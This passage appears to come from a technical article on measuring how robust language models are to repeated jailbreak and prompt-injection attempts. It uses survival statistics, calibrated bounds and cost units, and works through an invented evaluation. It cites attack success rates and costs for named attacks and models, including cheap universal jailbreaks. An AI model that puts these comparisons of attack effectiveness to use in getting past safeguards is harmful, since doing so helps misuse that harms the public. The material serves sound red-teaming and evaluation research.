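For n failed attempts, the limit is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand failed attempts cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting that chance to 5% requires a success rate below about 0.005% per attempt, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 failed attempts.

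The rule of three gives the worst plausible case for a target, which may be far from the typical case. In the mixed Beta population used earlier, only about 24% of targets that survive 1,000 attempts break during the next 1,000. That figure depends on how well the Beta distribution fits very hard targets, whereas the rule of three assumes nothing about how difficulty varies.

However, the rule can mislead when researchers apply it only to the survivors of a large test. If 1,000 targets all have a p of 0.5%, about seven will survive 1,000 attempts each by luck, and the limit of 0.3% will be too low for all seven.

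The rule also applies to counts of targets. Topol calls Qwen "completely resistant" to one category because none of the 20 requests in that category succeeded within ten tries. With 20 requests, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 14%, so as many as about one in seven similar requests could still succeed within ten tries.

Attempts in one conversation may not be independent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models gave fewer safe responses as users repeated the same harmful request. If p rises during a conversation, an upper limit on p based on the early attempts will be too low for the later ones.

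### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Tests sometimes stop at different points on different targets, for example because some attempts cost more than others. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each target for as long as it was under test. At each attempt i where at least one target breaks, let nᵢ be the number of targets still under test and dᵢ the number that break. The estimated survival function is the product of the shares that survive each of these attempts:

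S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all i up to t.

Suppose researchers attack ten targets. One breaks at attempt 2, two at attempt 5, one at attempt 20 and one at attempt 60. The researchers stop testing two others after 10 attempts and another after 50. The last two survive the full budget of 100.

| Attempt | Still under test | Broken | Share surviving | Estimated S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
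| 5 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

An estimated 37% of targets survive 100 attempts. Dropping the three targets whose tests stopped early would give two survivors out of seven, or 29%. Counting those three as robust would give five out of ten, or 50%.

With so few targets, the estimate is very uncertain. Talokar and colleagues' method for confidence intervals gives a range from 7% to 70% here. The estimator also doesn't predict what happens after attempt 100.

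The survival estimate assumes that the decision to stop testing a target is unrelated to how hard that target is to break. If researchers give up early on targets that seem hopeless, the targets still under test will be easier than average, and the estimate will be too low. Researchers can avoid this by setting each target's budget in advance, without regard to its difficulty.

If every target has the same budget, as in Topol's study and Talokar's, the numerators and denominators cancel and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just 1 − ASR@N. The survival curves are still more informative than a single success rate, but only because they give the rate at every number of attempts.

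Topol's curve for Phi-3 implies an average hazard rate of about 11% per try over the first five tries and 3% over the next five. Topol suggests that the model's safeguards may weaken during the early tries. But if each try starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of earlier tries, so they can't weaken its safeguards. The hazard rate would then fall only because the easy requests break first.

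### Averages up to the budget

Censoring also affects the average number of attempts. Treating an unbroken target as if it had broken on the last attempt makes the average too low. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) warns against the same mistake in evaluations of programs that detect sudden changes in data.

The restricted mean avoids the problem by answering a narrower question: how many attempts does an attacker who stops at a fixed limit make on average? It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. For the ten targets above, it is

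2 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.56 + 40 × 0.373 ≈ 52.5 attempts.

The restricted mean is 32 attempts if the limit is 50 instead of 100. The average over only the five broken targets is 18.4 attempts. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a restricted mean with a limit of 20 steps to measure how long agents wait before ending a task with a claim.

A restricted mean is finite even when the true mean is infinite, but it can't be interpreted without knowing its limit. The averages given earlier for the mixed Beta population are restricted means with the budget as their limit, so they depend on the budget.

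Talokar and colleagues use a related measure called restricted mean jailbreak discovery. They add up the shares of requests broken within s plans, for each s from 1 to 10. The sum is an average over requests, in which a request that breaks on the first plan counts as 10, one that breaks on the tenth counts as 1, and one that never breaks counts as 0.

The attack's success rates in English were 85% for Qwen3-Next, 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The discovery measure ranked the models in a similar order.

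The score is most useful for comparing two models with the same final success rate. If an attack breaks half the requests on each model, always on the first plan for one and on the tenth for the other, the scores are 5 and 0.5. However, a model on which 10% of requests break on the first plan has the same score as one on which every request breaks on the tenth, so researchers should publish the whole curve alongside the score.

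The same study also compares languages using a Cox model, which allows for differences between requests by giving each one its own baseline hazard rate. The model estimates how much a change of language multiplies that rate. Unbroken requests still affect the estimate because they are included in the number under test at each plan. Compared with English, Urdu multiplied the hazard rate by between 1.18 and 2.08 for Gemini 3 Flash, and Telugu multiplied it by between 0.44 and 0.74 for Qwen3-Next.

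### Calibrated lower bounds

The rule of three requires many attempts on every target. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use results from many prompts to predict how long a new one will hold. They count the responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. Their method gives each new prompt a lower bound on this number and aims for the bound to be correct for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. It has four steps:

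1. Train a program to predict the quantiles of the time to an unsafe response from the prompt. The 10% quantile, for example, is the time by which there is a 10% chance of an unsafe response.
2. Generate responses to a separate set of calibration prompts and measure how often an unsafe one arrives before the predicted quantile.
3. Choose the highest quantile level at which this error rate, and the rate at every lower level, is at most 10%.
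4. Use the prediction at that level as the lower bound for new prompts.

The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, although the bounds may then be too low to be useful. The responses to a prompt don't have to be independent, so in principle the method can cover an attacker who adapts. But new prompts must be random draws from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

The 90% coverage is an average over prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts never produce an unsafe response and the other 10% always produce one immediately. A lower bound of 1,000 responses for every prompt then has exactly 90% coverage, but it is wrong for every dangerous prompt, and those are the prompts an attacker would look for. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the coverage may not hold for prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds.

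The sampling budget limits how high the bounds can go. With an average budget of 100 responses per calibration prompt, researchers can check bounds of up to 1,000 by sampling up to 1,000 responses for each of a random tenth of the prompts. They then count each tested prompt ten times to account for the nine they skipped.

These weights make the estimated error rate noisier. If the target is 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 90% minus

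√((2γ² + 5)/m × ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the limit on the weights and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample invalidates the guarantee. The table applies this formula with 20,000 calibration prompts, a δ of 5% and an average budget of 100 responses.

| Highest possible bound | Limit on weights | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 72% |
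| 10,000 | 100 | none |

Actual coverage can be much closer to 90% than the formula guarantees. The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using 99,442 sentence openings from a dataset for measuring toxic language. A classifier judged whether each completion was toxic. Coverage stayed near 90% at every budget they tried, and larger budgets gave higher bounds.

The experiment used about 30 million responses, about 25 million of them to train the prediction program. The prompts were ordinary sentence openings rather than attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to break a model.

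### Spending the budget where it helps

Testing every prompt equally wastes effort, because prompts with long predicted times use most of the budget. Davidov and colleagues choose each prompt's chance of being tested to minimize the average weight within the budget. Chances below 100% are proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the prompt's predicted time, so among these prompts, one with 100 times the predicted time of another is a tenth as likely to be tested.

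They set these budgets before generating any responses, because deciding when to stop based on those responses could bias the result. But researchers can change the budget during a run if they make each decision at random with known probabilities.

Suppose evaluators continue every promising conversation past turn five and continue each of the others with a 20% chance. Their estimate is still correct on average if they count each continued unpromising conversation five times. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) studies dynamic budget allocation for multi-turn evaluations of this kind.

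Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, adapt the budget from one task to the next. Before each task, their method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed. In their experiments, the method either runs the agent up to that bound or skips the task, with probabilities that depend on earlier results and the remaining budget. The next bounds rise after a run reaches its bound without success and fall after a run succeeds in time.

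Counting every censored run as a miss would make these bounds too high, while ignoring unobserved misses would make them too low. In a test on medical document retrieval, with 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task, the adaptive method came close to its target of 90% coverage. Its bounds were also tighter than those of a simpler method that corrected for censoring but did not adapt its budget.

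Such an upper bound, applied to attacks, would estimate how many attempts are needed to break 90% of targets. If more than 10% of targets are unbreakable, no finite number of attempts is enough. Lotan and colleagues caution that their guarantees are not a complete certificate of safety.

### When only a proof will do

When n attempts on a target have all failed, we can't tell whether p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is zero or just far below 1/n. If p is one in 100,000, for example, 1,000 attempts will all fail 99% of the time, nearly as often as they would against an unbreakable target. But an attacker who can make a million attempts will almost certainly succeed.

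Biroli's runs with 10,000 variations of each request have the same limitation. *Escaping Alignment* estimates the chance of surviving N attempts as the share of possible sets of N variations, drawn from the 10,000, that contain no success. A request with one success therefore has an estimated 50% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts and no chance of surviving 10,000, while a request with no successes has an estimated 100% chance of surviving any number up to 10,000. But a request whose p is one in 10,000 is about equally likely to produce no successes or exactly one, at 37% each.

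Fitting a distribution of difficulty doesn't solve the problem either, as the example of the smooth and split sets showed. Anyone who claims that no attack can work therefore needs a proof or an argument from how the system is built. For example, if an agent cannot send email, no prompt injection can make it do so.

Certified robustness methods prove that no attack can succeed within a limited set of inputs. Suppose an image classifier's score for the correct label is 2 points above its score for any other label. If a change of size r can reduce this gap by at most 4r, then no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. This holds for every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented. The proof covers only that image and that way of measuring distance, so it may not cover a slight rotation that changes many pixels.

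A similar argument applies to defending a language model against text added to the end of a harmful request. Suppose a filter checks the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if it flags any of them. If the filter flags the original request, it will also block that request with any ending of up to 20 tokens, because one of the versions it checks is the original. Kumar and colleagues develop this idea in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (2023).

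The proof doesn't cover a longer ending, a paraphrase of the request, or any request that the filter fails to flag in its original form. The extra checks also block more harmless prompts. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt blocks about 19% of harmless prompts.

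## What a success rate at one budget leaves out

Two models can have the same success rate after 100 attempts but very different rates at other budgets. On model A, every target has the same per-attempt success probability p, about 1.3%. On model B, p varies between targets as in the mixed Beta population used earlier.

| Attempts per target | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 9.1% |
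| 5 | 6.4% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

With one attempt per target, A looks seven times as safe as B. After 1,000 attempts per target, an attacker has broken essentially all of A's targets, but about a tenth of B's remain unbroken.

A reader who has only a single figure can badly underestimate what a patient attacker can do by taking A's 1.3% as the share of targets at risk, or overestimate it by treating B's targets as equally hard.

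Which model is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer and tries each request once needs 76 attempts on average against A and 11 against B. An attacker who wants to be 99% sure of getting one particular answer needs about 350 attempts against A and about 370,000 against B.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Rankings of attacks also depend on the budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on five models using 200 HarmBench requests, with the same limit of 100 queries per request for each attack. They counted every response an attack obtained, including those from its warm-up phase.

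On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP broke 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. That lead is too large to be chance. With 100 queries, best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. It had clearly caught up with TAP, but it may not have overtaken it, because the gap is only nine requests out of 200. Best-of-N also needed more responses, which gave the automated judge more opportunities to accept a harmless one by mistake.

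At the full budget, TAP still used fewer queries on average than best-of-N (16.2 versus 27.4), counting each unbroken request as 100 queries. Which attack succeeded more often also varied between models. With 100 queries, TAP broke 85.0% of requests on GPT-4o and best-of-N broke 54.5%, but on OpenAI's larger open model best-of-N broke 71.0% and TAP broke 22.5%.

An attack that applies fixed templates did best at very small budgets. On Llama 3.1 8B, one template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single query, more than best-of-N or PAIR could manage with ten queries. But the attack has only eight templates, so its success rate cannot rise after the eighth query.

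Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while a fixed fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one response each. When they allowed each attack five responses per request, the fictional scenario led by 50 percentage points. They also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the smaller budget may not explain the whole change.

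Even at the same budget, the success rate depends heavily on the choice of attack. In a separate test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20 queries per request, He and colleagues succeeded on 2% of requests with best-of-N, 12% with TAP and 80% with their own new attack.

### Queries and computation

He and colleagues chose the query as their main unit because queries are easy to count, every attack on a deployed model needs at least one, and providers limit how often customers can query a model. But a query count leaves out the work an attacker does elsewhere. ReNeLLM, the attack that used the fewest queries in their main test, averaged only 3.9 per request, but it often called its attacker model several times before each query. The researchers acknowledge that their unit also omits the length of the responses, the price, and the labour of writing templates by hand.

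An attacker can also search on one model and use the result on another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient-based attack using only a small open model, then sent the resulting prompts to a larger one. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. They estimate that one pass through a model takes

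2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Attacks with the same query budget can require very different amounts of computation. In one gradient-based attack, each step counts as a single query but includes a gradient calculation and 128 passes through the model to compare candidate prompts.

For each attack, the researchers plotted the success rate against the average computation per request and recorded how much computation it took to break half the requests. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR broke 98% of requests within ten queries, compared with 86% for an attack using fixed templates. Yet the template attack reached 50% with about a third less computation, partly because it doesn't need an attacker model.

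The ranking of target models can also change with the attacker's compute budget. Under PAIR, Qwen3 4B was harder to break than a version with extra safety training at small budgets, but easier at larger ones. Under the gradient-based attack, the safety-trained version was easier to break at every budget. Within ten steps, the attack succeeded on 67% of requests to that version, compared with 36% for the original.

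An attack can need more computation on a larger model even when the search is no harder. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to break half the requests on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, which accounts for most of the increase.

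FLOPs are also hard to apply to commercial models. Outsiders can't count the operations, and attackers pay the provider's price rather than the cost of the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that FLOPs leave out practical limits such as memory and delay. Their tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters and stopped at ten steps, so they provide little evidence about long searches.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit an attack receives for a success that took many queries, since each query gives the defender another chance to notice. If an attack succeeds after K queries beyond the first, and N is the maximum, the success counts as

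1 − 0.2 × (K/N)².

On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 25%. After the discount, the rates were nearly equal, at 24.8% and 25.0%.

However, the discount is a poor measure of how quickly PAIR succeeded. The researchers ran all 20 iterations on each request, so every success received the maximum penalty, and PAIR's discounted score was exactly 80% of its success rate on all three models. The formula also divides by each attack's own limit, so a success after PAIR's full 20 iterations loses as much credit as one after 250 steps of a gradient-based attack.

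### Money and expert hours

Measuring the budget in money combines queries and computation at the prices an attacker pays. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt that sends 500 tokens and receives 1,000 costs 4.4 cents. At that price, 100 attempts on one of model B's targets would cost $4.40, and being 99% sure of breaking a particular target would cost about $16,000. Refusals are usually short, so the real costs could be lower.

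FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques. It also describes tests of four models, which used several hundred thousand prompts in total.

Developing an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and developing one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

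The $14,000 is a lower limit because the searches found nothing, so the costs for these two models are censored. The figures are also for a low-effort attacker who already has the toolkit, so they exclude the cost of building it. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Expert hours measure skilled labour, which the other units mostly leave out. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes to find one for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The testers broke every system they tried. The talk covers models from around the time of GPT-5, so the times are not current.

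The amount of work an expert does in an hour also varies, because testers differ in skill, improve with practice and may use automated tools that make thousands of queries an hour. We therefore can't convert seven hours into a number of attempts without knowing how the testers worked.

Random variation could also explain some of the gap between the ten minutes and the seven hours. If each time came from a single search, the second search took 42 times as long as the first. If the models were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long about 2% of the time with exponential search times, and about 9% of the time with lognormal search times and σ = 2. A single long search is therefore weaker evidence of a more robust model when search times have a heavier tail.

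### What developers publish

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 produced some of the most useful developer figures because they include success rates at more than one budget. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injections after 200 attempts in a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. The share of cases in which every attempt failed doubled, from about 21% to 43%.

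The success rate at 200 attempts doesn't show how much more effort an attacker needs because of the safeguards. If all targets were equally hard, about 360 attempts would bring the success rate back to 78.6%. If the unbroken share followed a power law with an exponent of 0.4 beyond 200 attempts, it would take about 1,100. If the 43% of targets still unbroken after 200 attempts were impossible to break, no number of attempts would be enough.

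In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. By the rule of three, 200 failures on one target are still compatible with a per-attempt success probability of about 1.5%.

A success rate can also be ambiguous when the number of attempts is known. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injections in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded and all scenarios were equally hard, the attack would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios broken, more than 99% of scenarios were not broken in 200 attempts.

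Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. These results apply at the budgets tested, and the order could reverse at larger ones, as it does for models A and B. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how long and how hard people searched.

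OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could have had a small chance of complying with every request, or it could have always complied with the same few. The refusal rate is consistent with both, so we can't use it to predict the result of repeated attempts.

The choice of test requests also matters. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI took a set of harmful requests, removed those that all its models had consistently handled safely, and inserted known jailbreaks into the rest. The full set had become too easy for the models, so removing these requests makes differences between models easier to see. But the removed requests are probably the hardest for an attacker, and those determine the tail, so success rates on the remaining requests would probably rise faster with repeated attempts than rates on the full set.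 Testing with known jailbreaks also provides little information about an attacker who searches for new ones.

VentureBeat contrasted Anthropic's figures with the cards OpenAI and Google had published by early 2026, which left out comparable results. Outside tests of Google's models, such as those by FAR.AI and by He and colleagues, help fill the gap, but they used different attacks and measured different things. For example, a cost of less than $300 for a universal jailbreak can't be converted into a success rate at 100 attempts.

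### Attacks that work on many targets

Reporting a cost per target assumes that the attacker has to search again for each target, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak. Davies describes one as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many interactions a harmful project would require.

Suppose one attempt in 20,000 produces a prompt that works on 75% of targets, and all other attempts fail. A test with 100 attempts on each of 200 targets makes 20,000 attempts. On average, it will break fewer than one target, a success rate below 0.5%. But it has about a 60% chance of finding at least one such prompt, and an attacker who tried that prompt on every target would break about 150 of them.

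The cost per answer depends on how often the attacker reuses what the search found. A $14,000 search works out to $14,000 per answer for one answer and $14 per answer for 1,000, plus the price of the queries. Other people may pay nothing for the search. FAR.AI found that the building blocks of some working jailbreaks were already public and took about 15 minutes to find online.

Reuse also reduces the number of independent searches in a large benchmark. If the same prompt works on 150 targets, researchers have observed only one search. To learn whether the cost of finding such a prompt is heavy-tailed, they would have to repeat the whole search independently many times.

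Developers can limit the reuse of jailbreaks by fixing the weaknesses they discover. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that an automated jailbreak OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 scored 10.0% before additional mitigations and 0% afterwards. Penligent notes that unknown attacks may still succeed. A fix reduces the value of one discovery, and an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer.

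### Defenders who block repeated failures

Most tests let the attacker continue until the budget runs out, but a provider may suspend an account after suspicious requests. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker blocked, and let V be the chance of breaking a target before that happens. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without a block, and the attacker is back at the start:

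V = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)V.

Solving for V gives

V = p/(p + d(1 − p)).

With d = 5%, an attacker with one account per target breaks about 21% of targets on model A and 44% on model B. The two models had the same success rate after 100 attempts, but few attackers now get that far, because an account that never succeeds lasts only 20 attempts on average. Blocking therefore favours the model that is harder to break in the early attempts.

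If the attacker can open new accounts, blocking raises the cost of each attempt instead of ending the search. If an account costs $20 and d stays the same, each failure costs an average of $1 in lost accounts, on top of 4.4 cents for the query. On a very hard target, 10,000 attempts would cost about $10,400 instead of $440. The distribution of attempts needed doesn't change, but fewer attackers can afford to reach its tail.

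Blocking can also change p. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, so an attacker's later attempts may be less likely to succeed than the first. If so, testing only from unflagged accounts would overestimate the success rate at large budgets.

How well blocking works depends on how reliably the provider detects attacks, which Menon and Cheng did not test. Blocking cannot stop someone from searching on their own copy of an open model. It also does less against an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak elsewhere and needs only a few queries to use it.

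### Small budgets and casual attackers

A developer could reply that most people who try to misuse a model soon give up, so a test with five attempts represents them better than one with 10,000. Model A is safer than model B against someone who stops after five attempts, even though an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts per target succeeds on every target with A. With five attempts, the chance of success on a given target is 6% for A and 29% for B.

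The argument is strongest when people act separately and each success does limited harm, as when someone wants a model to write an insulting message. The developer can then estimate the total harm from the number of people who try and their average chance of success. Blocking users strengthens the argument, because it can force even determined ones to stop early.

A success rate measured at a small budget is misleading when one success could harm many people. If 1,000 people each make five independent attempts at the same dangerous request, they make 5,000 attempts in total. At least one attempt will almost certainly succeed on model A, and the chance on model B is about 94% for a request chosen at random.

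Casual attackers may also start with a jailbreak that someone else spent a long time finding. Five attempts with a published jailbreak can be far more effective than five plain requests, so a test of plain requests would underestimate what these attackers can do.

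## What a robustness report should state

To apply a success rate to a particular attacker, a reader needs to know what the attack was, its goal and how long it lasted. Many published figures leave out at least one of these. A report with the nine items below would also show how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts and how far the evidence extends.

### What to include

1. The attacker, the targets, the judge and the unit of cost. Changing any of these can change the result completely. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% according to one that scored the content. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

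2. The success rate at several budgets, with confidence bands. *Escaping Alignment* argues that a wide spread of difficulty makes a model weaker against small budgets and stronger against large ones, so no single budget can represent the rest. The bands are needed because the targets are only a sample. With 200 targets, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, however many attempts each target receives.

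3. Quantiles of the time to success instead of a mean. The mean depends on when the test stopped and may not exist at all. If fewer than 90% of targets broke, the 90th percentile is "more than the budget".

4. The number of censored targets and the budget each one withstood. When Biroli left the hardest requests out of the fit for one Llama model, the estimated number of attempts for a median target fell from about 16 to about 8.

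5. The number of attempts and successes on each target, for every method. Other researchers can then fit their own curves and measure how far the methods overlap.

6. The restart and stopping rule, with independent repetition as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, under a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

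7. The pooled result of all methods, with the total number of attempts. Real attackers can use more than one method, but pooling also gives them more tries.

8. The judge's audited error rate for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports success rates of 60% and 46%.

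9. Any extrapolation, kept apart from the measurements and made under at least two tail shapes. Zhang and colleagues found that a single Beta distribution could not describe their targets, some of which broke on nearly every attempt while many others rarely broke. They had to add a group of targets with a success probability of zero.

### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a model with a best-of-N attack on 200 harmful requests. The attack makes 100 attempts on each request, even if an earlier attempt succeeds. The automated judge flags 520 of the 20,000 responses, and human reviewers confirm 480 of them.

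| Confirmed successes in 100 attempts | Targets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 102 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 26 |
| 6 to 10 | 17 |
| 11 to 27 | 12 |

The 40 false flags are only 0.2% of the harmless responses, but 19 targets have false flags and no real successes, so relying on the judge alone would have given 117 broken targets instead of 98. Reviewers also read 500 random responses that the judge had passed and found none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the responses it passed could still be harmful. That would be more than 100 responses, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

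Continuing all 102 unbroken targets to 10,000 attempts each could take about a million more attempts, so the developer picks 40 at random and continues each until a confirmed success or the 10,000th attempt. Of these, 19 break by attempt 1,000 and 30 by attempt 10,000. The run takes 141,000 further attempts, in which the judge flags 318 responses and reviewers reject 288. Without the reviewers, all 40 would almost certainly have counted as broken.

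After 100 attempts, 51% of the targets are unbroken, and a quarter of the sampled survivors are still unbroken after 10,000. The estimated unbroken share at 10,000 attempts is therefore 0.51 × 0.25, or about 13%.

| Attempts per target | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.8% to 3.0% |
| 10 | 17% | 14% to 20% |
| 100 | 49% | 42% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 64% to 81% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 79% to 93% |

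The developer also tries an adaptive attack that rewrites the prompt after each refusal and restarts every ten steps. In 100 attempts per target, it breaks 84 targets, 24 of which best-of-N missed. Together the two methods break 122 targets, or 61%, which is 12 points more than best-of-N alone broke in 100 attempts. But the pair used 200 attempts per target, and best-of-N alone would have reached about 58% with that budget, since seven of the 40 sampled survivors broke between attempts 101 and 200. The remaining three points could easily be chance.

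The finished report would contain the table of success rates and the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Best-of-N with random character changes, no access to the model's internals |
| Targets | 200 harmful requests, with the source and selection rule |
| Judge | Automated, with every counted success confirmed by a reviewer; 0.2% of harmless responses flagged; 0 of 500 passed responses harmful |
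| Unit of cost | One query to the model, about 4.4 cents |
| Time to success | Median 108 attempts; 75th percentile about 1,200; 90th percentile more than 10,000 |
| Censored targets | 62 after 100 attempts, 10 after 10,000 |
| Stopping rule | 100 attempts on every target; 40 random survivors continued to the first confirmed success or 10,000 attempts |
| Adaptive attack | 42% after 100 attempts, against 49% for independent repetition |
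| Both methods together | 61% after 200 attempts, against about 58% for best-of-N alone |
| Extrapolation to 100,000 attempts | 94% under a power law, 96% under a lognormal, 87% if the remaining targets are unbreakable |
| Results per target | Attempts and successes for each request and method, in a separate file |

The power law uses an exponent of 0.30, fitted to the first 100 attempts, and starts from the measured rate at 10,000 attempts. The lognormal is fitted to the results from 100 attempts onward. The invented counts follow a Beta distribution by design, so the power law's good fit is not evidence about real models.

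If the developer had published only the 2.4%, a reader who treated all targets as equally hard would have calculated that 100 attempts break 91% of them and 1,000 break them all. The measured rates are 49% and 73%, and about one in eight targets remains unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

Publishing only the 49% would also mislead readers into thinking that half the requests are safe, when about three quarters of the targets that survive 100 attempts break before the 10,000th.

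### Splitting a fixed testing budget

If the aim is to estimate the average success rate of a single attempt, new targets are worth more than repeated attempts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. With T responses in total and M per prompt, the variance of an average is

(M × V_between + V_within)/T,

where V_between is the variance between prompts and V_within is the variance between responses to the same prompt. For a fixed T, the variance is lowest at M = 1. In the invented evaluation, making one attempt on each of 20,000 targets instead of 100 on each of 200 would cut the standard error of the 2.4% from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.1.

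Other benchmarks show the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimate to the choice of questions.

New targets cost money, however, because someone has to write and check them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates that on a coding benchmark, repeated runs become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating a response. Five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much.

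Estimating the success rate at 100 attempts takes repeated attempts, though, and the best way to distribute them depends on the quantity being estimated.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a small pilot and then giving each question further samples in proportion to how much its results varied. This works for estimating an average, but in an attack, a target that never broke in the pilot shows no variation and would get no further attempts, even though such targets determine the tail. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than an even split.

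Kazdan and colleagues derive a different rule for estimating ASR@N. If each target's success probability p were known, the best number of attempts on it would be proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2N). To estimate ASR@100, a target with p = 0.5% should get about 30 times as many attempts as one with p = 5%, which 100 attempts will almost certainly break anyway. Without knowing p, they favour the targets that look hardest, which in simulations helped most when a few very hard targets were mixed with many easy ones.

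Feng and colleagues found that their predictions were less accurate when the number of attempts varied at random between targets, without such a rule, than when every target got the same number.

The two-stage design in the invented evaluation is a simple compromise between testing many targets and making many attempts on each. It used about 161,000 best-of-N attempts. Spread evenly over the 200 targets, these would have allowed about 800 attempts each, with no measurement beyond 800. The developer could instead have taken about 86 targets to 10,000 attempts, stopping each at its first success. The precision at 10,000 attempts would have been about the same, but at 100 attempts the uncertainty would have been 11 points instead of 7, and the estimate of p for each target would have been only rough.

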